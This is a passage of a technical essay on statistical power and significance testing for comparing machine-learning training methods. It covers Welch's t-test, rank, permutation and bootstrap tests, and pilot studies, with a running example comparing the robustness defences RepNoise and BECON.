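Much of the concern about run counts in machine learning began in deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns points for running forward, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average score during training. The curves looked like those of two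 different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

Those two figures describe an average over the whole of training, so Henderson and colleagues appear to have run the test at many points and averaged the results. The figures cannot come from a single test on the ten final scores, because a t of 9.09 with ten runs would give a p-value of about 0.00002. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that identical methods can look very different, but not how often they do.

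They also found that some papers averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few of a larger set. Reporting only the best few makes any power calculation invalid, because the formula assumes that every run is included. They did not recommend a number of runs, but suggested that power analysis might provide one.

Colas and colleagues took up that suggestion in their 2018 tutorial. It begins by comparing two sets of five runs of the same program, an implementation of the reinforcement learning method DDPG, on Half-Cheetah. Welch's t-test wrongly found a difference between the sets, and so did a bootstrap interval, which put the gap between 259 and 1,564 points. The tutorial calls the sets "Algo1" and "Algo2" and reveals that they came from the same program only after presenting both results.

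The second example from Colas and colleagues involves a difference that seems to be real. They compared two variants of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to the robot's actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. With five runs each, the action-noise variant averaged 3,523 with a standard deviation of 1,341, the weight-noise variant averaged 4,905 with a standard deviation of 990, and Welch's t-test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that ten runs each would give 81% power to detect a gap of that size. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, the standard deviations were 1,086 and 1,454, and the p-value fell to 0.0037. The action-noise variant had the larger standard deviation with five runs but the smaller one with ten.

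Their power calculations use a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction and therefore has a lower threshold. Most comparisons of methods use a two-sided test, which needs more runs. In this example, a two-sided test with five runs per method has about 36% power rather than 49%, and it takes 13 runs per method rather than 10 to reach 80%. A one-sided test makes sense only if the researcher chose the direction beforehand and would treat a large difference the other way as no result.

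### Power measured by simulation

The formula is an approximation because it assumes that the standard deviations are known. An actual test estimates them from the same runs, so it requires a larger gap. With five runs of each method and equal standard deviations, the threshold is about 2.3 standard errors instead of 1.96, and with three runs it is about 2.8.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured the power of several tests by simulation. They drew scores for two imaginary algorithms from normal distributions with equal standard deviations and means that differed by a chosen relative effect size, then applied the test. They repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. The table shows how often Welch's t-test detected the difference at the 0.05 threshold.

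| Runs of each method | Relative effect size 0.5 | Relative effect size 1 | Relative effect size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.115 | 0.370 |
| 5 | 0.089 | 0.269 | 0.771 |
| 10 | 0.186 | 0.553 | 0.988 |
| 20 | 0.340 | 0.862 | – |
| 30 | 0.478 | 0.966 | – |
| 50 | 0.693 | – | – |
| 100 | 0.940 | – | – |

With three runs per method and a relative effect size of 0.5, the test detected the difference about 5% of the time, which is how often a test with a 5% false positive rate would find a difference between identical methods. RepNoise and BECON also had three runs each, and their estimated relative effect size is 0.64, so a nonsignificant result was close to certain whether or not BECON is better.

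The simulations agree well with the formula. In terms of the relative effect size d, the formula becomes n = 15.7 / d², because the two variances add up to twice the pooled variance. This gives 63 runs for an effect of 0.5, 16 for an effect of 1 and 4 for an effect of 2. Because the standard deviations are estimated, a run or two more is needed. This matters little at 63 runs but a lot at 4, since even 5 runs give less than 80% power for an effect of 2 in the table.

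The formula's figure of 63 runs for an effect of 0.5 is consistent with the simulations by Colas and colleagues, even though they recommend "about 100". They simulated 50 runs, which gave a power of 0.69, and 100 runs, which gave 0.94, but nothing in between. Their recommendation is therefore the first value they tried that passed 0.8.

The table also applies to Verma's example, in which a gain of 5 points equals one standard deviation. A caption in the book describes such a gain as defensible after three runs, but the table under it lists the evidence as only suggestive at three runs and defensible at 16. The simulated power with three runs is 0.115, which supports the book's table.

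Once each method has about 20 runs, the power of the test depends little on whether the results follow a bell curve. For a relative effect size of 1 and 20 runs of each method, Welch's t-test had a power of 0.862 with bell curves, 0.870 with two-peaked distributions and 0.864 with strongly skewed ones. The shape matters more with very few runs. At three runs, the power was 0.115 with bell curves and 0.193 with the skewed distributions. The higher power is not necessarily an advantage, because the shape of the distribution can also raise the false positive rate.

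### The comparison with 192 runs of each algorithm

Colas and colleagues trained two widely used algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on Half-Cheetah. SAC's mean was higher by 0.93 pooled standard deviations. By sampling from these runs, they estimated how often a smaller study would have found the difference. They report that tests of the mean, including Welch's, reach 80% power with 10 to 15 runs of each algorithm, and rank-based tests with 15 to 20.

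Those two ranges appear to be the wrong way round. The formula gives 19 runs for an effect of 0.93. In the paper's table for this comparison, the columns labelled as the ordinary t-test and Welch's t-test show zero power with two runs, while the columns for the two rank-based tests show more. In all the other tables, the rank-based tests have zero power with two runs, because two scores against two can't produce a small enough p-value when only their order counts. If the labels are swapped, Welch's power is 0.64 at 10 runs, 0.78 at 15 and 0.84 at 20, so it passes 0.8 between 15 and 20 runs, a little below the formula's 19.

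A study with five runs would need an effect somewhat more than twice as large, rather than the three to four times larger that they suggest. When they resampled the SAC and TD3 scores with a relative effect size of 2, five runs already gave a power of 0.75.

The number of runs needed is always an estimate, and some uncertainty remains even after 192 runs of each algorithm. The 95% interval for the relative effect size is about 0.93 ± 0.2, and across that range the formula gives between 13 and about 30 runs. This uncertainty is much smaller than for RepNoise and BECON.

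### Pilot studies

A pilot is a small set of runs for estimating the standard deviations before choosing the size of the main study. The estimates can be wrong, and if they are too low, the main study will have too few runs.

Colas and colleagues illustrate this in the 2018 tutorial with a relative effect size of 0.9, for which their one-sided calculation gives 17 runs of each algorithm. If a pilot estimated both standard deviations at 0.6 of their true value, the same calculation would give 7 runs each, and the real power would be a little under 50%. They chose 0.6 because it is a typical low estimate from five runs. A single method's estimate is that low about one time in six, but the pooled estimate from both methods is only about 6% of the time, so the example is closer to a bad case than a normal one.

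Knopov and Shvai tested run counts based on small pilots, using their collection of 1,000 image classifiers for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of 60,000 small photographs). In each trial, they picked five runs for each of two imaginary methods as a pilot and calculated the pooled standard deviation. They used it in a formula to find the number of runs needed for a power of 0.8, then drew that many new runs from the rest of the collection. They then applied an equivalence test, which is used to show that two methods differ by less than a margin, to the new runs. Both methods were really the same, so the test should have confirmed equivalence in 80% of trials.

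It did so in 66% of 5,000 trials with a margin of 1.73 points, and in 60% with a margin of 1 point. Sizing the study with the standard deviation of all 1,000 runs instead raised these figures to 79% and 80%, so the shortfall came from the pilots. About two thirds of the pilots gave too low a run count. At the 1.73-point margin, the median pilot gave 9 runs of each method, compared with 12 from the full collection. At the 1-point margin, it gave 24, compared with 33.

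Power falls short of 0.8 for two reasons. First, variance estimates are skewed, with many slightly too low and a few much too high, so most pilots underestimate the variance even though the average estimate is correct. Overestimates raise power less than underestimates lower it, because power can't rise much above 0.8 but can fall far below it. Second, a minority of seeds score much worse than the rest, and about 60% of the time the ten pilot runs include none of the worst 5% of seeds. In simulations with normally distributed scores, where only the first reason applies, the power was 0.72 and 0.69.

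Their remedy is to put the upper 80% confidence bound on the variance into the formula in place of the pilot's estimate. This bound should exceed the true variance in 80% of pilots. For two methods with five pilot runs each, it is 1.74 times the estimated variance. Using it raised the power to 0.80 at the wider margin and to 0.78, slightly short of the target, at the narrower one. On these uneven scores, however, the bound exceeded the full collection's variance in only 61% of pilots. The rule also requires more runs. At the wider margin, the average study used 50 runs in total, including the pilot, compared with 34 when the researcher used the pilot's estimate unadjusted.

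The table extends the calculation to other pilot sizes. It assumes that both methods' results are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The second column gives a 95% range for how the number of runs the study needs compares with the number estimated from the pilot.

| Pilot runs of each method | Runs really needed, relative to the pilot's answer | Multiplier for the upper 80% bound |
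|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.36 to 8.3 times | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.46 to 3.7 times | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.57 to 2.2 times | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.67 to 1.7 times | 1.2 |

Colas and colleagues advise at least 20 pilot runs, while Knopov and Shvai suggest 4 to 6. Twenty runs of each method can take more compute than the main study, so the first recommendation is hard to follow for large models. A pilot of five to ten runs combined with the upper bound is a reasonable compromise if the researcher has enough compute for the larger main study it may require.

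### From equivalence tests to tests of difference

Knopov and Shvai simulated equivalence tests, but their main lesson also applies to tests of difference. In both, the run count is a constant times the variance, divided by the square of a gap or margin, so a pilot that underestimates the variance by a third makes either kind of study about a third too small. If scores follow a bell curve, a test of difference planned with this formula has an average power of about 0.73 when the researcher uses the variance estimate from a five-run pilot, and about 0.89 when they use the upper bound instead. The corresponding figures for Knopov and Shvai's equivalence test, also with bell curves, were 0.72 and 0.89 at the wider margin.

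The exact results of 0.66 and 0.80 do not apply to a test of difference, because they depend on how unusually bad seeds affect an equivalence test. A researcher planning a test of difference may also be tempted to estimate the gap from the pilot, along with the standard deviations, whereas an equivalence study's margin comes from a practical decision. The pilot's gap is noisy too, and researchers are more likely to continue with a new method when that gap happens to be large, so the planned study tends to be too small.

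Knopov and Shvai advise leaving the pilot runs out of the final test. If the researcher reuses them, the size of the study depends on data that the test analyses, so the researcher has to check separately that the false positive rate still holds.

The three published runs each of RepNoise and BECON could serve as a pilot if they are complete training runs of the defences. Their spreads are so different that the variances should not be pooled, so each needs its own upper bound. With three runs, that bound is 4.5 times the estimated variance, and the formula then gives about 310 runs of each method to detect a 5-point gap. A pilot of ten runs each would lower the multiplier to 1.7. If the standard deviations stayed the same, the count would then drop to about 120, still far above the 70 from the unadjusted estimates.

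## Comparing mean robustness with Welch's t-test

Researchers usually start their analysis by comparing the two methods' mean robustness scores. Welch's t-test divides the observed gap between the means by its standard error and gives the probability of a ratio at least that far from zero if the true gap were zero. B. L. Welch published it in 1947 as a version of Student's t-test that still works when the two groups have different variances.

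Student's t-test combines both methods' runs into one estimate of the variance, which makes sense only if both methods vary equally from seed to seed. In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues point out that two different algorithms rarely do. One method may reach similar solutions from every seed while the other occasionally fails. RepNoise's variance across runs is 80 times BECON's after the 20-epoch attack and about 650 times BECON's at the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The difference can also be small; for example, TD3's standard deviation was 15% larger than SAC's.

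Using Welch's test from the start is simpler than first testing whether the variances differ and using Student's version if they don't seem to. Welch's test has slightly less power when the variances really are equal, but the preliminary check is nearly useless with few runs. With three runs of each method, the standard F-test for two variances detects a difference only when one sample standard deviation is more than 6.2 times the other.

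### The statistic and its degrees of freedom

For methods A and B with means x̄_A and x̄_B, the test statistic is

t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

Welch's test compares t with a t-distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails, because the standard deviations are estimated from the same few runs. The distribution's shape depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimate of the noise. The middle 95% lies within ±2.04 for 30 degrees of freedom, ±2.78 for 4 and ±4.30 for 2, compared with ±1.96 for a bell curve.

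Student's test has n_A + n_B − 2 degrees of freedom. With unequal variances, t does not follow any t-distribution exactly, so Welch's test uses the closest one, found by a method that F. E. Satterthwaite published in 1946. For bell-curve scores, a variance estimated from n runs has a variance of its own, 2σ⁴/(n − 1). The squared standard error of the gap adds two such estimates, so its variance is

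2(σ_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + 2(σ_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1).

A single variance estimate with true value V and ν degrees of freedom would have variance 2V²/ν. Setting the two expressions equal, solving for ν and replacing the true variances with the estimated ones gives the Welch–Satterthwaite formula:

ν = (s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [ (s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1) ].

The degrees of freedom usually aren't a whole number, which doesn't matter. They always lie between the smaller of n_A − 1 and n_B − 1 and the n_A + n_B − 2 used in Student's t-test. With equal numbers of runs, they reach the upper limit when the two standard deviations are equal and approach the lower limit when one is much larger than the other.

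The 95% confidence interval for the true gap is

(x̄_A − x̄_B) ± t* × √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B),

where t* is the value that cuts off the outer 5% of the t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom.

### RepNoise against BECON

The table shows the results of these formulas for the three runs of each defence after 20 epochs. A positive gap favours BECON, because lower harmful scores are better.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
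|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 32.33 − 25.55 | 6.78 |
| Squared standard error | 220.34/3 + 2.77/3 = 73.45 + 0.92 | 74.37 |
| Standard error | √74.37 | 8.62 |
| t | 6.78 / 8.62 | 0.79 |
| Degrees of freedom | 74.37² / (73.45²/2 + 0.92²/2) | 2.05 |
| Two-sided p-value | | 0.51 |
| 95% interval | 6.78 ± 4.20 × 8.62 | −29.5 to 43.0 |

Six runs give barely more than 2 degrees of freedom because RepNoise accounts for 99% of the squared standard error, and its variance is estimated from only three runs. Student's test would give the same t, since both methods have the same number of runs. But it would use 4 degrees of freedom, which lowers the p-value to 0.48 and narrows the interval to [−17.2, 30.7]. That narrower interval assumes that both defences vary equally, which is hard to believe here.

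At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the gap is −0.75 points with a standard error of 11.6. The p-value is 0.95, and the interval runs from −50.5 to 49.0.

The interval contains every true gap that a two-sided Welch test at the 0.05 level would not reject. It includes zero, but also very large advantages for either defence, so the data can't show that the two are equally good at that setting, even with a p-value of 0.95.

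The p-value also stays the same if all the scores shrink by the same factor. If the 20-epoch gap and both standard deviations were fifty times smaller, the p-value would still be 0.51, but the interval would run from −0.6 to 0.9. With a margin of 5 points, that interval would show that any difference is too small to matter. The real interval includes gaps of more than 5 points in either direction, so a researcher can't tell whether the choice of defence matters.

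The lower end of the real interval is impossible, or close to it. BECON's mean harmful score is about 25.6 and the score can't go below zero, so RepNoise can't be ahead by much more than 26 points. The formula doesn't account for the limits of the scale.

### Accuracy with two to five runs

Comparing two means with unknown and unequal variances is called the Behrens–Fisher problem. Welch's t-test is an approximate solution, so its false positive rate can differ from 5% even when the scores are normally distributed. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, measured this rate by drawing 100,000 pairs of samples in each of several situations. He also tested a ranked t-test, which replaces the scores with their ranks before applying Student's test.

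| Situation (true gap zero) | Student's t-test | Welch's t-test | Ranked t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 runs each, equal spreads | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.9% |
| 3 runs each, one standard deviation 4 times the other | 8.3% | 5.5% | 15.7% |
| 3 runs each, both strongly skewed | 3.4% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| 5 runs each, equal spreads | 4.9% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| 5 runs of the steadier method, 2 of the noisier | 27.1% | 10.4% | 30.9% |
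| 2 runs of the steadier method, 5 of the noisier | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.6% |

The last two rows also use standard deviations in a ratio of 4. De Winter concludes that there is no objection in principle to a t-test with as few as two observations per group, and he prefers Student's version because Welch's has less power. That preference suits experiments where both groups vary about equally. The second row is more realistic for training methods, and Student's test gives too many false positives there. With three runs per method, its false positive rate can rise to 10.9% as the ratio of the standard deviations grows, and RepNoise's standard deviation is nine times BECON's.

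The fifth row covers an easy mistake in a robustness paper, which is to compare many runs of a new, stable method with only two runs of an older, erratic one, perhaps because the older method needs a lot of compute. Student's test estimates the variance mostly from the stable method, but the uncertainty in the difference between the means comes mostly from the erratic one. As a result, the test gives a false positive more than a quarter of the time when the means are equal. Welch's test does much better, but its false positive rate is still twice the intended rate. Running the noisier method more times fixes the problem, and giving that method more of the runs is also the best way to divide a fixed total.

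Recent work in statistics mostly supports Welch's test, with reservations. *A Laplace equation approach to the Behrens–Fisher problem* (2026) derives the exact distribution of t and still describes Welch's approximation as robust and good at controlling false positives. The exact distribution depends on the ratio of the true variances, which is unknown in practice, so it doesn't directly provide a better test. *Inference with few treated units* (2025), a review of methods for studies with very few treated subjects, cites conditions, including normally distributed observations, under which an unequal-variance t-test with adjusted degrees of freedom keeps its false positive rate at or below the stated level.

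*Revisiting the Behrens-Fisher Problem* (2026) compares Welch's interval with an older one by P. L. Hsu, which sets the degrees of freedom to one less than the smaller number of runs. For normally distributed scores, Hsu's interval contains the true difference in means at least 95% of the time, whatever the number of runs and the variances. Welch's interval is typically shorter but has no such guarantee. For RepNoise and BECON, Hsu's interval runs from −30.3 to 43.9, almost the same as Welch's. The intervals differ more when the two methods have similar spreads. With three runs each and equal standard deviations, Hsu's interval is 55% wider.

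The harshest recent criticism of Welch's test is in *A unified approach to the Behrens–Fisher problem* (Nagananda and Kim, 2025), which claims that the test's false positive rate can be as much as 60% too high or too low with ten observations per group. This can't be right for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. With ten runs per method, Welch's threshold for t always lies between 2.10 and 2.26, the values for 18 and 9 degrees of freedom. The tails of the true distribution are also between those of the same two t-distributions in heaviness. The false positive rate must therefore be between about 3.6% and 6.5%, at most 30% off. The claim may hold at much stricter levels, where small differences in the tails matter more.

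### Simulations with scores that don't follow a bell curve

Robustness scores often don't follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and Colas and colleagues designed their 2019 simulations to find out how much this matters. They drew scores from three kinds of distribution: normal, bimodal (two equal peaks, as when runs either succeed or partly fail) and log-normal (most scores close together, with a long tail of high ones). They scaled each to a standard deviation of 1 and also tried doubling the standard deviation for one of the two simulated algorithms. Then they paired the distributions in every combination and added the real SAC and TD3 scores.

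To measure false positives, they gave both algorithms the same true mean, or the same true median for the two tests that use ranks, the ranked t-test and the Mann–Whitney test. The Mann–Whitney test compares every run of one method with every run of the other and counts how often the first method wins. They repeated each comparison 1,000 times at the 0.05 level, so a measured rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

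| Distributions compared | Student's and Welch's t-tests | Mann–Whitney and ranked t-tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal, with equal or doubled standard deviations | About 5% | About 5%, but ranked t-test too high below 5 runs |
| Two bimodal, one standard deviation doubled | Slightly above 5% below 10 runs | Above 10% with any number of runs |
| Two log-normal, one standard deviation doubled | About 7%, even with 50 runs | At most 5% above 10 runs |
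| Normal against log-normal, log-normal standard deviation doubled | About 10%, even with many runs | Very high, and rising with more runs |

Welch's t-test always had a slightly lower false-positive rate than Student's. The permutation test gave too many false positives with fewer than five runs, and Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than ten. They warn even more strongly against using the bootstrap with few runs.

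The t-tests go wrong in the last row because a skewed distribution produces correlated errors in the sample mean and standard deviation. Suppose one method gives a terrible score in a tenth of its runs. Three runs will miss every such failure 73% of the time, and the method will then look better and more consistent than it is. If two methods are equally skewed, both are subject to the same errors, which largely cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other. That is why de Winter's false positive rates were below 5% for two strongly skewed samples of three, but 15.3% for a test of one such sample against a fixed value.

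Colas and colleagues conclude that t-tests with fewer than five runs usually produce too many false positives. De Winter's figures don't support this for Welch's test when the scores are normal or equally skewed. The warning does apply when the methods' distributions differ in shape, and three or four runs are too few to rule that out.

### Why rank tests fail when the shapes differ

Rank tests can do poorly on skewed scores, although textbooks often recommend them for scores that aren't normal. Two methods can have the same median without being equally likely to win. Suppose one method's scores follow a normal distribution and the other's follow a standard log-normal one, scaled to the same standard deviation and shifted to the same median. A random draw from the log-normal then beats a random draw from the normal about 56% of the time, because its high scores are far above the median and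 its low scores only just below. The Mann–Whitney test detects this imbalance, so it becomes more likely to report a difference as the runs accumulate, even though the medians are equal.

Whether this is an error depends on the claim. If the claim is about the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other, then 56% is a real difference and the test correctly detects it. The result is misleading for a claim about means or medians.

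The high false positive rate in the bimodal case has a different cause. Suppose the noisier method's runs all fall outside the range of the steadier method's runs, half above and half below. Each noisy run then beats either every steady run or none of them. With many runs, this makes the variance of the number of wins 1.5 times the variance assumed by the test, which raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 11%. This agrees with the rates above 10% in the simulation.

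RepNoise and BECON show the same pattern. The BECON runs lie between 24.57 and 27.47. One RepNoise run is below that range and the other two are above it. BECON has the better score in 6 of the 9 pairs, which gives an exact Mann–Whitney p-value of 0.70. The ranked t-test gives a p-value of 0.57.

### Permutation tests with three runs

The exact permutation test gave p = 0.4 for the same runs. With three runs of each method, its p-value can never be less than 0.1. The smallest possible p-value falls to 0.029 with four runs of each, which allow 70 ways to assign the labels, and to 0.008 with five, which allow 252.

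The 2019 simulations nevertheless list a power of 12% to 59% for the permutation test with three runs, depending on the gap. These numbers are consistent with a program that counts only the relabellings with a strictly larger gap than the observed one. If all three runs of one method beat all three of the other, no relabelling has a larger gap, so such a program reports a p-value of zero instead of 0.1. This happens 10% of the time when the methods are identical, so the program's false positive rate would be 10%. The ranked t-test has the same problem because it gives a p-value of 0.021 for complete separation, which explains the 9.9% false positive rate in de Winter's simulations.

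The advice from Colas and colleagues against using permutation tests with fewer than ten runs therefore seems to reflect their program more than the test itself. A researcher with four or more runs per training method can use an exact permutation test, which keeps the false positive rate at 5% or less whenever the two methods have identical distributions of results.

### A stricter significance level

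Welch's test can have a false positive rate of 7% to 10% when scores are skewed, so Colas and colleagues recommend a threshold such as 0.01 instead of 0.05. They reason that the real rate should then stay below 5% even if it is somewhat higher than the stated rate. Their simulations all used the 0.05 threshold, so they did not measure how well this works.

Testing at the 0.01 significance level instead of 0.05 takes about 50% more runs for the same power. If the number of runs stays the same, then for normal scores and a true gap of one standard deviation, power falls from 55% to 29% with ten runs of each method, and from 86% to about 67% with twenty.

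In very small studies, the stricter level can make a significant result impossible. With the standard deviations observed at 20 epochs, the observed gap between RepNoise and BECON would have to be 36 points to reach significance at 0.05 and 82 points at 0.01. BECON's mean is 25.6, so RepNoise's mean would have to be about 108 to reach significance at 0.01, which is above the scale's maximum of 100.

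### A case in which three runs were enough

Three runs per method can be enough if the gap between methods is large compared with the seed noise. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested a language-model design that stores information about earlier text and predicts the next word in separate streams of computation. Most of their results come from a single training run each. To check for seed noise, they trained the new design and three alternatives at 131 million parameters with three seeds each, varying both the data order and the initial weights. They measured validation loss, the error in predicting unseen text, so lower is better.

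The new design's mean loss was 0.0495 lower than the standard model's and 0.0153 and 0.0161 lower than the other two. Welch's test gave one-sided p-values of 0.0004, 0.0017 and 0.0022. The two-sided p-values, which are twice as large, are all below 0.005.

The smallest of these gaps, 0.0153, is about 5.5 pooled standard deviations (t = 6.78). The observed gap between RepNoise and BECON is 0.64. With three runs of each method, a two-sided Welch test at the 0.05 level requires an observed gap of at least 2.3 pooled standard deviations if the spreads are equal. The required gap rises to as much as 3.5 if only one method's results vary.

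The same results show why t has to be interpreted together with its degrees of freedom. The gap of 0.0161 had a larger t than the gap of 0.0153 (7.88 against 6.78) but also a larger p-value. The p-values imply about 3.0 degrees of freedom for the first gap and 3.6 for the second, so the two methods' spreads were less equal in the first comparison.

Three runs were enough here because validation loss hardly changed from seed to seed. Robustness scores often vary much more, so three runs may not be enough for them. The check also covers only one model size, and the larger models have only one run per design.

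### What three runs can show about normality

Welch's p-value assumes that scores are normally distributed, which nobody can check in a tiny sample. De Winter cites the psychologist Sidney Siegel, who made this point in the 1950s and argued that researchers should therefore use rank tests. The simulations above undermine his recommendation.

With three runs, no score can be more than 1.155 standard deviations from the mean, because an outlier also inflates the standard deviation. So a rule that flags runs more than two standard deviations from the mean can never flag one. RepNoise's score on its first seed is 1.12 standard deviations below its mean, and BECON's is 1.15 above.

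The Shapiro–Wilk test, a common test for normality, also gives no useful information about how either method's scores are distributed. With three runs, its result depends only on where the middle score lies between the other two. RepNoise passes with a p-value of 0.48 despite having one very low score. BECON fails with 0.023 because its second and third seeds happen to differ by only 0.04 points, but it passes at the other attack setting with 0.18.

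A researcher can estimate how often Welch's t-test gives false positives by running one method many times, if it takes little enough compute. In the 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of a single reinforcement learning algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and compared them with Welch's t-test. Both groups came from the same algorithm, so any significant difference was a false positive. With small groups, the false positive rate was somewhat above 5%, and they suspected the scores' two-peaked distribution was the cause. A researcher could do the same with robustness scores by training a smaller model a few dozen times with one of the two methods. This wouldn't measure the error rate when the other method's scores have a differently shaped distribution, which is where the 2019 simulations found the largest errors.

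## Bootstrap confidence intervals

Welch's interval assumes that each method's scores follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to check this. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, avoids that assumption by treating the observed runs as if they were all the runs a method could produce. A program draws new samples from those runs and measures how much the gap between the methods varies from sample to sample. The same procedure works for a mean, a median or almost any other summary, which is partly why it is popular in machine learning. But a few runs represent all possible runs poorly, and with fewer than about ten the intervals are noticeably too narrow.

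### Resampling the runs

Colas and colleagues describe the procedure in their 2018 tutorial as an alternative to Welch's t-test. For two methods with n runs each, it has four steps:

1. Draw n runs at random from the first method's n runs, with replacement, so that the same run can come up more than once. Do the same for the second method.
2. Average each new sample and record the gap between the two averages.
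3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Sort the recorded gaps and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. These are the ends of the 95% percentile interval.

If zero lies outside the interval, the researcher calls the gap significant at the 0.05 level. When runs are paired by seed, the bootstrap resamples whole pairs instead of separate runs.

With three runs per method, random resampling is unnecessary because there are few enough possible resamples to list them all. Three draws with replacement from RepNoise's three runs can produce 27 ordered samples, which have only ten different averages.

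| RepNoise runs drawn | Number of orders | Average harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| First seed three times | 1 | 15.74 |
| First twice, third once | 3 | 22.80 |
| First twice, second once | 3 | 25.28 |
| First once, third twice | 3 | 29.85 |
| Each seed once | 6 | 32.33 |
| First once, second twice | 3 | 34.81 |
| Third three times | 1 | 36.91 |
| Second once, third twice | 3 | 39.39 |
| Second twice, third once | 3 | 41.87 |
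| Second three times | 1 | 44.35 |

BECON also has 27 orders, but its averages all lie between 24.57 and 27.47. Pairing every average from one method with every average from the other gives 27 × 27 = 729 gaps, where a positive gap favours BECON. Since 2.5% of 729 is 18.2, the ends of the interval are the 19th smallest and 19th largest gaps, −9.8 and 18.8 points. Welch's interval for the same runs is −29.5 to 43.0, so the bootstrap interval is 39% as wide. At the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the bootstrap interval is −23.7 to 12.7, compared with −50.5 to 49.0 for Welch's.

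Both ends of the 20-epoch interval come from resamples that contain a single RepNoise run three times. The chance of drawing the first seed all three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. The lower end is therefore that run's score minus a typical BECON average. No resampled average can fall outside the range of the observed runs, so even the full range of the 729 gaps, from −11.7 to 19.8, is less than half as wide as Welch's interval.

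### Why the interval is too narrow

The bootstrap underestimates the variance of a mean. The average squared distance of n runs from their own average is smaller than s², because s² divides by n − 1 and the bootstrap in effect divides by n. A resampled mean therefore has

variance = (s² / n) × (n − 1) / n.

Knopov and Shvai note that the factor (n − 1)/n is severe at two or three runs. With three runs, it reduces the variance to two thirds of its value, which lowers the standard error of the gap between RepNoise and BECON from 8.6 points to 7.0.

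The percentiles cause the rest of the error. The bootstrap interval extends about 2 of its own standard errors either side of the observed gap, as it would for a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. Welch's interval extends 4.2 standard errors either side, because six runs with such unequal spreads leave the standard deviation very uncertain. The bootstrap's standard error is 0.82 times Welch's and its multiplier is 0.48 times Welch's, so its interval is 39% as wide.

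With two runs of each method, the bootstrap can draw 16 equally likely combinations of runs. The largest gap comes from one of them, and so does the smallest. Each therefore has a probability of 6.25%, which is more than the 2.5% cut from each end, so the 95% interval runs from the smallest to the largest difference between a run of one method and a run of the other. It excludes zero only if both runs of one method beat both runs of the other. If the methods are identical, the four runs can fall in six equally likely patterns, two of which separate the methods completely, so the interval wrongly excludes zero one time in three. Knopov and Shvai derive this result for scores without noise from the test items, and it holds for any continuous distribution of scores.

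### Rejection rates in simulations

In 2019, Colas and colleagues compared the bootstrap with Welch's t-test on the same simulated scores. The table shows how often each test detected a true gap of half a standard deviation when both training methods' scores were normally distributed.

| Runs of each method | Bootstrap | Welch's t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.298 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.229 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.206 | 0.089 |
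| 10 | 0.256 | 0.186 |
| 20 | 0.378 | 0.340 |
| 50 | 0.717 | 0.693 |

With two runs, the bootstrap would find a difference in a third of comparisons even if the methods were identical. It detects a difference twelve times as often as Welch's test, but most of those detections are due to chance. Its detection rate falls as the number of runs rises from two to five, whereas a test that responded to the true gap would detect it more often with more data.

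The figure of 0.298 also understates how often the bootstrap finds a difference, because the table appears to count only detections in the right direction. The figure nearly matches the probability that both runs of the better method beat both runs of the worse one, which is 0.299 for a gap of this size. In about 8% of comparisons, both runs of the worse method would beat both runs of the better one, and the researcher would declare the wrong method better.

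Colas and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the bootstrap test "should never be used for sample sizes below N=50". In their plots, the false positive rate was very high with small samples and approached 5% only above about 40 runs. Their 2018 tutorial had already cautioned that the test assumes a sample large enough to represent the underlying distribution.

The threshold of 50 is strict. For normally distributed scores with equal spreads, the two errors described above imply a false positive rate of roughly 19% with three runs of each method, 12% with five, 8% with ten, 6% with twenty and 5.5% with fifty. Welch's test reached 7% to 10% in the same simulations when the scores were skewed, so a researcher who accepts that error has little reason to reject a bootstrap with twenty runs of each method, but does have reason to reject one with five.

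### Pooling runs over many tasks

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, nevertheless recommend bootstrap intervals for studies that compare algorithms on a suite of tasks with only three to ten runs per task. Researchers in reinforcement learning often train an algorithm on dozens of Atari games, rescale each score so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, and report the mean or median over the games. Five runs on each of 50 or more games can take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor, so most groups cannot do fifty runs per game.

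The stratified bootstrap resamples the runs separately within each task. With N runs on each of M tasks, the program draws N runs with replacement for every task, calculates the summary over all M × N scores, and repeats. It then computes the percentile interval as before.

They also recommend the interquartile mean, which pools all M × N scores, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A few games with enormous scores can dominate an ordinary mean, and the median would not change even if the scores on almost half the games fell to zero. The interquartile mean is a compromise between the two, and its intervals are much narrower than the median's.

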